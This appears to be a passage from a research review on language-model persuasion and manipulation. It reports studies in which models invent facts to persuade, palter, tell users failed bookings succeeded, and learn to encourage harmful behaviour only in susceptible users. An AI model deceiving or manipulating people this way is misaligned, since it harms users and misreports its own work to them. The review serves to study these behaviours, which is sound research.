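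Researchers would first need a probe that detects, before the model chooses, whether the model predicts that a given sentence will leave the parent believing somebody failed. That prediction depends on both the sentence and the parent, so a probe that detected only the word "some", or only what the parent knew, would not be enough. The probe would also have to work on new descriptions of parents and do clearly better than a classifier given only the text.

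The next step would be to alter the representation so that the model no longer predicts that "some" will suggest a failure. A model with the goal of not misleading the parent should then become more likely to say "Some students passed", because the sentence would no longer seem misleading, while a model with the goal of making the parent believe that somebody failed should become less likely to say it, because the sentence would no longer seem to have that effect. Steering that only made the word "some" more or less likely would push both models in the same direction.

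The researchers would also have to check that they had changed the right thing: when asked, the model should still report that everyone passed but give a different answer about what the parent will conclude. They would need to repeat the test at several points in a conversation, because *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) found that the effect of steering can reverse. Steering that made a model answer as if every statement was factual had the opposite effect after a conversation about chakras.

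If the model's answer about the parent changed but its choice of sentence did not, the model would have a prediction that it wasn't using to make the choice. Qwen similarly identified that people wanted recognition but offered them feedback anyway. If neither the answer nor the choice changed, the result would mean little, because the researchers might have altered the wrong direction.

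## Persuasion games that require a model of the listener

Researchers who can't alter a model's internal prediction about a listener can instead design a conversation that a speaker will rarely win without knowing what the listener believes and wants. Large persuasion trials don't require this knowledge, because a good stock argument may work on many people regardless of what they think. In *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) built a game that does require it, called MindGames.

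In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) wanted to separate two ways of dealing with other minds. Someone with an associative theory of mind has learned which situations go with which behaviour, for instance that people look for things where they last saw them. They can predict that John will look for his cat in the basket where he last saw it, without attributing any belief to him. Someone with a planning theory of mind has a causal model of beliefs and desires, so they can also work out which belief to change to change what John does. In the paper's example, a person trying to persuade a friend to go vegan might first find out whether the friend cares about animals, the environment or time spent cooking.

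### How a game works

In one game, a persuader and a target discuss three proposals for AI policy. Each proposal will raise, lower or not affect the safety of language models, the speed of their development, and public trust in them, which makes nine facts in total. The persuader knows all nine and wants the target, who knows only five, to choose proposal A.

Suppose the target likes safety, speed and trust equally. It gives a proposal one point for each effect it likes, subtracts one for each effect it dislikes, and ignores effects it doesn't know about. It lacks four facts: A speeds up development, B speeds up development, B raises trust, and C reduces safety. The table shows how its scores change, with starting scores invented to fit the example.

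| What the target has learned | A | B | C | Its choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| A speeds up development | 1 | 0 | 1 | C |
| A speeds up development and C reduces safety | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| All four missing facts | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

The target stays with C in the second row because it keeps its initial preference when there is a tie. The persuader therefore has to disclose the two facts about A and C and withhold the two about B. Praising A is not enough, and telling the target everything makes the game unwinnable because the persuader can't take a fact back. The researchers set up every game so that the target initially prefers a proposal the persuader doesn't want, and would choose the other unwanted proposal if it knew everything.

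In the first experiments, the target was a program the researchers call a rational bot. GPT-4o read each message and recorded which facts it disclosed and which questions it asked, and the bot then updated its scores. The bot answered questions truthfully but never volunteered anything, and rhetoric had no effect on it. It also took every disclosure at face value and drew no inferences from what the persuader left out, whereas a judge in the Stick Contest could become suspicious. The persuader had eight messages of up to 300 characters each.

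In one version of the game, the persuader could see what the target knew and valued. In the other, the game hid this information and the persuader had to ask for it.

A persuader who disclosed n facts at random, possibly repeating some, would win with probability

P(n) = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the chance of never mentioning either of the two facts that spoil the game. The term in brackets is the chance that both necessary facts come up among the other seven. The probability peaks at 7.5% when n is 6. The bot experiments compared persuaders with a slightly stricter benchmark of 10%.

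### Results against the bot

The table gives the share of games in which the bot chose the persuader's proposal. Each figure comes from about 200 games, and 124 people took part.

| Persuader | Target's mind shown | Target's mind hidden |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (2025) | 78% | Not above chance |
| o3 (2026) | 65% | 6% |
| People (2025) | 22% | 29% |

Both models did significantly better than people when they could see the target's mental state and significantly worse when they couldn't. Moore and colleagues don't give a single clear win rate for o1-preview in the hidden games, but their comparisons imply one between 10% and 20%. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, won about 70% of games when it could see the target's mental state. GPT-4o and two Llama models won 20% or less, which suggests that extended reasoning accounted for R1's higher win rate in that version. None of these four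 models did notably better than o1-preview in the hidden version.

People did no better when given the information, and the difference between 22% and 29% was not significant. The researchers suspect that many participants had trouble following the instructions and keeping track of up to 17 pieces of information. Some people won every game they played and others won none. Because of an error, the researchers later reran the human games in which the target's mind was shown, so the two human figures are not strictly comparable.

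The messages show how people and o3 differed. These are averages per game from the 2026 paper.

| Persuader | Questions, hidden | Facts disclosed, hidden | Questions, shown | Facts disclosed, shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6.1 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| o3 | 4.7 | 5.3 | 3.3 | 4.0 |

In the hidden games, o3 asked almost as many questions as people did, but it disclosed twice as many facts. Asking before disclosing matters because disclosures are irreversible. In one hidden game, o3 opened by praising proposal A for speeding up development and raising public trust. It didn't ask what the bot valued until its fourth message, and the bot replied that it disliked both effects. By then o3 had disclosed four facts. It then invented sizes for the effects, including a "10-point" change in safety, which the bot ignored. One successful human persuader began by asking what the bot was choosing and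 what it liked and disliked, and won it over with the fourth message.

The earlier model, o1-preview, also did this in hidden games, disclosing an average of 2.3 facts in its first message, compared with 0.5 for people. More messages didn't improve its success rate, while people's rose from zero after one message to 20% after three and 29% after eight.

### What the models could do when they saw the target's mind

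Even when the persuader can see the target's mind, it must work out how each fact would affect the target's choice and withhold true, relevant facts that would lead the target to a better decision. This is paltering, like the tutor's "some passed", and o1-preview and o3 were much better at it than people. When o1-preview could see the target's mind, it almost never disclosed so much that the game became unwinnable, but it did so in about an eighth of games when the target's mind was hidden.

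Moore and colleagues argue that an associative theory of mind could be enough here. A persuader could look for facts that match the target's stated preferences and rely on the rule that people choose whatever suits them best. This is possible, since a persuader in the example above would win by telling the target what they will like about A and dislike about C, and not mentioning B, without imagining the target's reasoning.

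But this rule still uses the target's beliefs and values to choose words, and a persuader following it would need different facts for a target with different values. Of the four capacities needed for manipulation with foresight, the models showed at least a simple form of predicting the listener and of choosing words accordingly, in pursuit of a goal the target didn't share. They lacked the ability to find out about the target for themselves. It's hard to see why that should separate association from causal understanding, since a persuader could also learn "ask before you tell" as a rule.

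### Why the models failed when they had to ask

The best-supported explanation is that language models fail to ask the right questions. In 2025, Moore and colleagues found that the models asked about everything the target knew and valued in at most 23% of games, while people did so in about 40%. They then tried four variants of the hidden game that encouraged asking to different degrees, with 20 games per variant.

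A hint that the persuader might want to ask about the target's preferences led o1-preview to ask more but did not help it win. Showing it an example of a perfect game raised its success to 60%. In the most explicit variant, it had to choose from a list of actions, such as asking about a value or disclosing a fact, and reply in a fixed format. It then won 80% of games, about as many as when it was shown the target's mental state.

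With only 20 games, 80% is compatible with a true rate of about 58% to 92%, but it is still far above chance. So o1-preview could gather the information, remember it and use it to choose facts, at least once the options were laid out. That fits poorly with the claim that it had no usable model of the target, and better with the idea that it didn't realize, unprompted, that it needed to ask. Moore and colleagues consider knowing what to ask an essential part of theory of mind, because a speaker with a good model of someone will notice what that model is missing. By that definition o1-preview did fail, but its failure was narrower than their word "absent" suggests.

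In some variants, the models without extended reasoning asked about everything in up to 100% of games and still didn't win more often. DeepSeek-R1 improved only when given the list of actions. Weak planning over several steps better explains these models' failures. It may have contributed to o3's failure as well, but nobody has reported o3's results on these variants.

Classifier error probably explains less. The researchers compared GPT-4o's classifications of 74 messages from across their experiments with a human rater's. The two agreed 89% of the time on whether a message disclosed a fact and 95% of the time on whether it asked a question. Most of GPT-4o's mistakes were omissions. It missed 8 of 34 messages with disclosures and 3 of 17 with questions. A missed question would hurt a persuader more in the hidden version, but not by enough to cut o3's success from 65% to 6%. The same classifier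 also processed people's messages. But the check did not cover whether GPT-4o recorded the right fact about the right proposal. The variant with a list of actions also did not use the classifier, so part of o1-preview's improvement there may have come from the bot no longer misreading its messages.

The bot also breaks Grice's cooperative principle by withholding things that any helpful person would mention, such as "I don't care about speed". A model trained mostly on cooperative conversations may have learned to wait for such remarks. That habit would be reasonable with people, but it would make the model fail against the bot even if it could model a more forthcoming listener. People presumably have the same habit, but they noticed that the bot required a different approach.

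### When the target is a person

In the later experiments, the targets were people instead of a bot. In the first of these, the researchers assigned each target a set of values and paid a bonus for choosing the proposal that best fit them. In the second, the researchers surveyed the targets about their own values beforehand and let them choose freely. The table shows how often o3 and human persuaders won, with the number of games in parentheses.

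| Persuader | Assigned values, hidden | Assigned values, shown | Own values, hidden | Own values, shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 51% (43) | 66% (35) | 43% (23) | 94% (18) |
| People | 34% (44) | 35% (62) | 37% (57) | 54% (48) |

All the results in the hidden games are clearly above the 7.5% that random disclosure would give, so o3 could persuade people under the conditions where it had failed against the bot. In both experiments, o3 did significantly better than human persuaders when it could see what the target knew and valued. Its leads in the hidden games, 51% against 34% and 43% against 37%, were not significant.

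These numbers exclude more than half of the games in each experiment. The first experiment had 152 participants and 413 games. The researchers dropped 47 unfinished games and another 182 in which the target's first choice, made before any messages, did not fit the assigned values, which left 184. The second had 79 participants and 422 games, of which 146 remained after similar exclusions. Among completed games with people's own values, the researchers excluded over 70% of o3's games and about half of those with human persuaders. The 94% figure represents 17 of 18 games.

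The persuader can't have caused these exclusions, because targets made their first choice before the conversation began. But so many exclusions make the results fragile. With people's own values, o3's improvement from 43% to 94% was significant, but it was no longer significant when the researchers put the excluded games back. With the target's mind shown, o3's lead over people just missed significance in the original analysis after a correction for testing several hypotheses (p = 0.051), and it became stronger with the excluded games included. Including them also made o3's lead in the hidden version significant. So there is fairly good evidence that o3 persuades at least as well as the average participant, but only weak evidence that it needs to see the target's mind to do so.

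o3 hardly asked anything. In hidden games with assigned values, it averaged 0.4 questions and 4.4 disclosures, while people averaged 1.6 and 1.9. Moore and colleagues conclude that it persuaded without planning over the target's mind. They support this by replaying the conversations to the rational bot, which would have chosen o3's proposal in only 2% of these games.

But the figure for human persuaders was also 2%, and it was zero when they could see the target's mind. The researchers think people can plan over a listener's mind but save the effort when they don't need it. So these experiments show that persuasion can succeed without the careful disclosure the bot demanded, but the evidence that o3 can't plan this way comes from the hidden games against the bot, as Moore and colleagues acknowledge.

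The replay also exaggerates how differently people and the bot behaved. People made the same choice the bot would have made 61% of the time, and in another 20% of games they chose something equally good given what they had learned. Ties may explain much of the difference. In the example above, the target has no reason to prefer C to A after hearing one fact in A's favour. The bot stays with C, but a person might choose A to be agreeable, so one fact could be enough to win.

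In the remaining 19% of games, people chose a proposal that was better for them than the bot's choice. Moving someone from C to A can help them if A is better than C, even though the persuader is hiding that B is better still. Targets could earn a dollar a game for finding the best proposal, and their average bonus was nine cents.

### Other ways to win

The researchers suggest that o3 succeeded with people partly by flooding them with information. Its messages were about three times as long as those of human persuaders. But their analysis gives this explanation little support. In the experiment with assigned values, o3 kept its advantage after they controlled for the number of facts and the length of messages, and longer messages were associated with less success. With so few games, and with o3 writing nearly all the long messages, it's hard to separate the effect of message length from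 the effect of o3 itself.

Another explanation, suggested by the conversations, is that o3 made things up and so had less need to find out which true reasons would work. The game specifies only whether a proposal will raise, lower or not affect something. In a game about school lunches, o3 claimed that a rival proposal would waste 15–20% of the food. In another, about ocean energy, it described turbines that would serve as artificial reefs and a fund for restoring kelp and coral. It persuaded both targets. The bot would have ignored such details. Nobody has counted how often o3 invented things or tested how much it helped.

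Some of these inventions were tailored to the listener. When one target said that the health of the oceans mattered most, o3 immediately presented its proposal as the one for people who put oceans first, and added invented figures for biodiversity. The target had volunteered this priority, so o3 didn't need to ask about it, but it did need to use that information to choose its reply. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that o3 was only reciting stock arguments, though a single conversation can't establish how often it adapted in this way.

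### Later models and related tasks

Neither MindGames paper tests a model newer than OpenAI's o3, which dates from April 2025. Related tasks from 2026 give some idea of how later models might do, but none combines a fixed set of facts, hidden values and a listener who answers only when asked.

The closest is a planning task without conversation. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (June 2026) asked models to give characters particular beliefs by moving people and objects between rooms. To make Olivia wrongly believe that the coffee machine is in the kitchen, a model could bring her in to see it, send her out and then move it. The model influences her beliefs by controlling what she sees, as it does in MindGames by controlling what the target hears. Some of the 600 tasks required beliefs about other people's beliefs.

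On the 440 tasks that involved false beliefs, GPT-5 succeeded about 80% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 48%, Claude Opus 4.1 36% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 34%. Forty people, who used a drag-and-drop display instead of text, scored between Sonnet and GPT-5. The researchers also turned each task into a story with questions about what the characters would believe. Gemini got every question right for 84% of these stories but produced the required beliefs in only 34% of the tasks. For most of the models, understanding how a belief arises did not guarantee being able to produce it, but GPT-5 did about equally well on the stories and the tasks.

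This result weakens the case that models are generally unable to take other minds into account when planning. It doesn't show that GPT-5 would win the hidden version of MindGames, because the characters in this task do whatever they are told and have no values to discover, so the model doesn't need to ask them anything. Slater and colleagues also caution that models may have found shortcuts, and the models' success varied more than people's between settings such as a hotel and a military base.

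Asking is something a model can learn. In October 2026, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, trained a small Qwen model to persuade a larger one that was playing a character with a hidden reason for resisting. The character might hold a firm belief, feel that its identity was under threat, dislike pressure or have mixed feelings. After each reply, the researchers put three yes-or-no questions to a copy of the character, such as whether the persuader had understood its real worries. They rewarded the persuader for the change in the answers:

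rₜ = (Bₜ − Bₜ₋₁) / 2

Here Bₜ is the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no" after turn t, averaged over the three questions. The persuader had no access to these numbers during the conversation. It also received a reward at the end of the conversation, based on the character's decision and another model's rating of its strategy.

The trained model won full agreement in 52.5% of 120 new scenarios, compared with 25.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, the best of the untrained models, and 35.8% for a version trained only on the final reward. About 80% of the trained model's opening messages contained a question about the character's concerns. Its later messages moved to concrete plans and requests for a decision.

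However, Claude Haiku 4.5 also tended to ask first and propose later, without any such training. This suggests that not all later models had the habit of telling before asking, and that asking first doesn't guarantee success. The trained model may have learned a good general order for a conversation, as an amortised habit, or it may have become better at using the answers. Liu and colleagues didn't separate these possibilities. A further test could scramble the character's answers to the opening questions and check whether the persuader's later arguments changed to match.

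In *A Thousand Faces*, another study from October 2026, Zhuang, Zhang and Zhou tested whether it helps a persuader to estimate the listener's views explicitly. They wrote 1,000 characters whose opinions rest on particular experiences. For example, two people might both find camping exhausting, one because the tent leaked and the other because she had to do all the shopping, driving and cooking. A better tent would win over only the first. A DeepSeek model tried three ways of persuading the characters, each of whom was played by one of three models.

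| Method | DeepSeek as target | GPT-5 nano as target | Qwen3.6 as target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuade directly | 19.5% | 25.2% | 4.9% |
| Plan from inferred beliefs and desires | 21.5% | 34.5% | 6.1% |
| Update arguments from estimates of the target's stance | 37.4% | 48.9% | 10.0% |

Estimating the target's changing stance roughly doubled success with every target. As with the listener check in the Wavelength study, the model seems to have had information about its audience that it didn't fully use when it answered without this step. The extra planning steps may also have helped in ways unrelated to the listener. The large differences between columns are a reason for caution about simulated targets, since the same persuader with the same method won five times as often against GPT-5 nano as against Qwen. The model playing the target also judged whether the persuader had succeeded.

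A model acting on someone's behalf can also disclose too much. *Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) reported that GPT-5.5, negotiating a rental for a user, revealed the user's budget and lease constraints to the other party. A landlord who learns that a tenant has to move by Friday can infer that the tenant will pay more, even though disclosures like these may look like helpful answers to reasonable questions.

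To measure such leaks, Huang and colleagues gave the agent's replies to another language model, the opponent, which had no access to the user's private information, and scored how much of that information it could reconstruct. They then trained three small models with a reward for progress on the user's task, minus half the leakage score. This cut leakage by 31 to 44 percentage points in single exchanges. The score depends on what an opponent can infer, so it can penalise hints as well as outright disclosures. But the trained models may have learned which topics to avoid without predicting what any particular opponent would conclude. The opponent in training always started with no information about the user, so the models were never trained to account for what a better-informed opponent could infer from the same reply.

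## Misleading answers in training and in use

Training that rewards any successful answer could also teach a model to mislead people, even if the model doesn't predict what they will conclude. Whether that would count as manipulation depends on the definition, and the main dispute is about intent.

### Does manipulation require intent?

Many definitions of manipulation centre on concealment. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for example, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective that the person can't see. This leaves open whether the system must intend to manipulate. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) argues for keeping intent in the legal definition, to exclude systems that manipulate only incidentally. Its notion of intent is fairly undemanding, since a system intends an effect if we can understand it as reasoning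 or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective. It also warns against relying too much on concealment, because people who guilt-trip others manipulate them quite openly.

Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, avoid the question of intent by defining deception as manipulating someone by inducing false beliefs. They call deception strategic when it depends on rewards or instructions. A strategically deceptive system can give true answers when it has an incentive to, but gives misleading ones when it has a stronger incentive to mislead. They acknowledge that their broader category of deception includes accidental falsehoods that most people wouldn't call deception.

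Other definitions look at the effects. A legal analysis, *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), suggests that courts could infer a system's intent from its designers' aims, or ask whether the harm was foreseeable, as they do in negligence cases. Tarsney's *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* argues that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards than we apply to people. *ChatGPT for President! Presupposed content in politicians versus GPT-generated texts* (Garassino, Brocca and Masia, 2025) calls communication manipulative if it benefits the speaker at the listener's expense.

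Garassino and colleagues studied presuppositions, which present a claim as if it were common ground. When Emmanuel Macron speaks of starting to build a European power, he presupposes that nobody has been building one, and a listener may accept this without considering it. GPT-4's political speeches contained many potentially manipulative presuppositions, but it tended to use verbs like "start" in stock phrases, while French and Italian politicians varied their wording more. This pattern looks like imitation, which Jones and Bergen list as one source of deceptive output, along with rewards during training and instructions in the prompt.

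A regulator who wants to protect users can reasonably ignore how a system came to mislead them. But only the definition based on planning involves foresight. Under a definition that doesn't involve planning, a shop's chatbot that says "in stock" whenever this leads to a sale, and tells the truth otherwise, would be strategically deceptive even if it had learned this by trial and error and represented nothing about its customers.

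### Winning approval for wrong answers

The best-known experiment on this kind of learning used models that are now long out of date. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks and asked people to check the answers. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators each had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and earned twice as much if they were correct. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own test cases.

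The researchers used two rewards for the reading task. One came from a model that imitated people's judgements of such arguments, and the other from a model that predicted which chatbot replies people generally prefer. The table shows how often evaluators accepted a wrong answer.

| Task and source of reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
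| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training raised the overall approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved the answers. The models had become more convincing when they were wrong. Before training, an argument might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other. After training, the arguments were more consistent and their made-up evidence was more believable. One evaluator cited invented statistics as the reason for agreeing. The models' programs also became harder to read, and some faulty ones passed every test the evaluators wrote.

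Reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain this. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct instead, the models improved, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often.

### Selection without prediction

The programming task shows how a model can learn to mislead people without considering them. Its reward involved no human judgement. A program earned the full reward if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem, a rule the researchers chose because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. Training therefore favoured programs that handled simple cases, whether or not they handled hard ones, and the programs often passed when evaluators later tried simple cases of their own. Wen and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned to predict the evaluators' tests, but a model that had only learned to get simple cases right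 would have misled the evaluators just as well.

The same can happen with arguments. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model defends a wrong answer with a made-up statistic half the time and with a vague argument the other half. Raters approve 60% of the statistics and 40% of the vague arguments. If each round of training multiplies the probability of each type by its approval rate and rescales, the model uses statistics 60% of the time after one round and 98% after ten. The raters' beliefs determine which type becomes more common, but the model doesn't need to represent those beliefs. Some orchids evolved to resemble bees by a similar process, without any ability to predict what a bee will see.

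None of this rules out planning. Predicting raters would help a model earn their approval, so training might also teach it to predict them. Researchers could test for this by describing to the model a kind of evaluator that did not appear in its training, such as one who has the real statistics, or one who always tests programs on very large inputs. A model that plans for its evaluator's approval should stop inventing statistics for the first and take more care with large inputs for the second, while a model with a fixed habit should behave as before. The researchers would also have to check that the model understood the description, because a planning model that misunderstood it might not change its behavior either.

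Wen and colleagues also tested their models with a probe that had been very good at detecting deliberate sabotage in a model other researchers had trained to write flawed code. The probe did little better than guessing. This is only weak evidence that the models weren't deliberately deceiving anyone, because the probe may not work on other models or other kinds of error.

### Targeting susceptible users

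A model in training usually knows nothing about the person rating its answer, so it can only learn what works on raters in general. Users reveal much more about themselves. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a model learns from its users' approval. The researchers repeatedly trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

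In one setting, the model had to do a task such as booking a flight with a tool that always failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to react badly when told. The model learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to raise doubts about whether the user should travel at all. In another setting, the model acted as a therapist. Users told it about a harmful desire, such as taking drugs again, and rated it highly for encouraging them. Within a few rounds the model learned to encourage them, although it had started with ordinary safety training.

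The researchers then made only some of the therapy users susceptible. The model read a short description of each user, suggesting that the person either was gullible and dependent on the chatbot or made their own decisions. Only the gullible, dependent users rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when they were just 2% of users, the model learned to give them such encouragement while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This model showed nothing unusual on standard tests for flattery and toxicity.

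This result may not show foresight, even though the facts stay the same and the model's words change with the listener. The model had met both kinds of user in training, and each kind had rewarded a different reply, so it could have learned two habits and a cue for switching between them. Williams and colleagues found that the exact cue didn't matter, and that the targeting also appeared when the descriptions didn't call anyone gullible. They compare the targeting to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. Changing the listener is therefore a good test of foresight only if the new listener differs in a way that training hasn't already rewarded the model for responding to.

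To try to prevent the behaviour, the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The booking assistant then stopped lying about bookings and used subtler ways to steer people away from booking. Selection would produce this change even if the model were not being cunning, because the filter caught the obvious lies but left in the less obvious nudges that still earned approval.

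Williams and colleagues also let a trained therapy model write out private reasoning, which it had not done in training. When they gave it two descriptions of the same user, it often planned to manipulate the version described as susceptible, nearly always claiming that this was for the user's own good. If the reasoning caused the replies, it would be fairly direct evidence of intent. But the model sometimes misread the user's situation to justify the reply that training had rewarded, so the reasoning may have been a rationalisation. The researchers call it "motivated reasoning" and draw no firm conclusion about intent.

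These experiments used simulated users who were unusually easy to please, so no real person was misled. The researchers argue that this matters less than it seems, because a small minority of real users giving similar feedback could be enough to produce the same behavior. That is plausible for the therapy setting, the only one in which they tested small minorities.

### True statements that mislead

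In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked at whether training on approval makes models less concerned with the truth. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech made without regard for its truth. In their main experiment, a shopping assistant answered questions about a product feature the customer wanted, such as 5G. The assistant was told that the product had the feature, was told that it didn't, or wasn't told either way. The table shows how often an 8-billion-parameter Llama model claimed that the product had the feature, before and after training for immediate customer satisfaction.

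| What the assistant's information said | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

To see whether the model had become confused, the researchers asked it multiple-choice questions about the same features and treated the probabilities of its answers as its beliefs. They then calculated an index of indifference to truth:

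BI = 1 − |r|

Here r is the correlation between the model's beliefs and its claims. The index is 0 if the claims follow the beliefs perfectly and 1 if they are unrelated. Training raised the index by 0.285. The model's beliefs apparently changed little, but its claims to customers depended on them less.

The index would also be 0 for a liar who always claims the opposite of what she believes. A speaker who misleads by choosing words carefully has to keep track of the truth, as the tutor selling resit lessons does to avoid revealing that everyone passed. The Llama model instead moved towards saying yes regardless. A cynical salesman with foresight might do the same, but so would a model that had only learned that customers like to hear yes.

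Most of these claims were false or unsupported, but Liang and colleagues also measured paltering, as when an assistant says that a fund has historically shown strong returns and leaves out its high risk. After training, paltering increased by 57.8% in the shopping task and by 7.9% on a broader set of 2,400 scenarios. Before training, paltering and unverified claims reduced the value of customers' choices by similar amounts. After training, the estimated harm from paltering nearly doubled, from 0.49 to 0.89 on the researchers' scale, while the harm from unverified claims stayed about the same.

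These figures depend on labels from a language model, o3-mini, which agreed with the majority of human raters 70% to 90% of the time. The raters, however, agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict. The definition of paltering also includes an intention to mislead, which neither people nor o3-mini can determine from an answer. An answer that left out the fund's risk by mistake would get the same label as one that left it out on purpose.

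In a separate test with no further training, the researchers told models to serve both the user and an institution with its own commercial interests. GPT-4o-mini's paltering rose by 9.7% and its unverified claims by 26.1%, and the other models showed similar increases, which is evidence that incentives matter. This comes close to meeting Jones and Bergen's definition of strategic deception, since the misleading answers depended on the instructions. Asking GPT-4o-mini to reason before answering also increased its paltering, by 11.5%. The reasoning may have helped it select which truths to leave out, or may just have made its answers more promotional, which would fit the even larger rise in empty rhetoric.

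### Estimating what a speaker wants

Researchers can infer which goals would best explain a model's choice of words, instead of labelling its answers. They use the RSA speaker from the theory section, with a utility that combines several goals, and estimate the weight of each goal.

Liu, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?*, used a game in which a guide advises a tourist who is about to pick one of three mushrooms. Each colour and pattern adds to or subtracts from a mushroom's value. The guide knows these numbers, and the tourist doesn't. The guide's utility is

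U = λ × helpfulness + (1 − λ) × honesty

Honesty is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. Helpfulness is the average value of the mushroom the tourist would pick after hearing the statement. A guide with a λ of 0 cares only about honesty, and one with a λ of 1 cares only about helpfulness.

When the models could choose any of 30 statements, asking them to reason first moved several of them towards helpfulness. The estimated λ rose from 0.68 to 0.90 for the chat version of Llama 2 and from 0.50 to 0.85 for the tuned version of Mixtral. Most of the models also told more falsehoods, and a larger share of these falsehoods were helpful, such as exaggerating the value of spots when the best mushroom was spotted. For GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, λ stayed at about a third and they always told the truth, so the game didn't require lying.

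In these tests, the versions of Llama 2 and Mixtral trained on human feedback were more honest and more helpful than the originals. This is compatible with Liang and colleagues' findings, because their training rewarded customers' satisfaction before the customers could find out whether a claim was true, whereas general chat training covers many tasks where people can check. What the feedback rewards seems to matter more than whether a model is trained on feedback.

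A second experiment gives better evidence about prediction. The guide could make a particular statement or stay silent. Suppose spots add 1 to a mushroom's value and blue subtracts 2. "Spots are +1" is always true, but it will mislead a tourist whose only spotted option is blue. With reasoning, GPT-4 Turbo was more willing to make true statements when they would lead to a better choice. Under a neutral prompt, it refused to say anything false. When told to care only about being helpful, it was more willing to say false things the more they would help, as people were by default.

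Here the facts and the sentence stay the same, and the model's choice depends on what the sentence would lead the listener to do. The model may have taken a shortcut by finding the best mushroom and checking whether the statement mentioned one of its features. Even so, it chose words for their effect, and an instruction changed how much falsehood it would accept to get that effect. The game makes choosing words this way unusually easy, because the prompt includes every number and the tourist believes whatever the guide says.

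Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, studied a harder conflict, between telling the truth and being kind. Someone asks what you thought of their cake, and you would give it one star out of five. The model has eight possible replies, four descriptions and their negations. People who want to be both informative and kind tend to choose something like "not amazing". The speaker's utility has three parts:

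U = ω₁ × ln L₁(s | u) + ω₂ × E[V(s)] + ω₃ × ln L₁(φ | u)

The first part rewards the speaker for conveying her true opinion, s. The second rewards her for leaving the baker with a pleasant belief, where V(s) is the number of stars the baker thinks the cake got. The third rewards her for seeming to have a certain balance of motives, φ, which runs from 0 (wholly kind) to 1 (wholly informative). The ω terms weight the three parts. Because L₁ is a pragmatic listener, the speaker anticipates both implicatures and what the baker will think of her.

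When told to make the baker feel good, models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all shifted towards seeming kind. They put more weight on appearances and less on conveying the truth. Murthy and colleagues had predicted this pattern for flattery, along with little weight on the baker's actual feelings. The weights shifted more in the models than in people given the same instructions. When no goal was stated, versions that reasoned before answering generally tried to seem more informative than versions that didn't, by about 0.2 on the φ scale.

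This seems to conflict with the finding that reasoning led some models to tell helpful lies. One possible explanation is that reasoning strengthens whichever goal the task makes most prominent. For a guide, that goal is to get the tourist a good mushroom, while for a person with a known opinion of a cake, it is probably to report that opinion. Murthy and colleagues' results partly fit this explanation, since a small amount of reasoning also strengthened the shift towards flattery when the prompt asked for flattery.

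The researchers also followed two smaller models, Qwen and Llama, through preference training. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training, and the choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of feedback data or training method. Much of a model's balance between truth and kindness may therefore come from the text it was first trained on.

As with other RSA fits, a stored habit of calling bad cakes "not amazing" would produce the same weights as imagining the baker's reaction. The fitted values predicted new choices with about half the error of randomly drawn values. That is a weak baseline, and the comparison doesn't test whether a model of a speaker who doesn't consider the listener would fit equally well.

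### What large persuasion trials say about mechanism

If models persuade people by predicting how each listener will react, they should be more persuasive when they have information about the listener. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of this. Nearly 77,000 UK adults talked with one of 19 models about a political issue, and rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after. The table shows how much several factors added to the change in opinion.

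| Factor | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.43 |
| Telling it to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Choosing each reply with a predictor of opinion change, open models | 2.32 |
| The same, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Each additional factual claim | 0.30 |

Personalisation helped, but by less than a point with every method the researchers used. The personal information used included the person's initial opinion and their reasons for it, and in some versions their age, gender and politics. Other studies disagree about how much personalisation matters. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) notes that one found messages fitted to people's psychological profiles significantly more persuasive, and suggests that the findings conflict partly because studies define and carry out personalisation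 differently.

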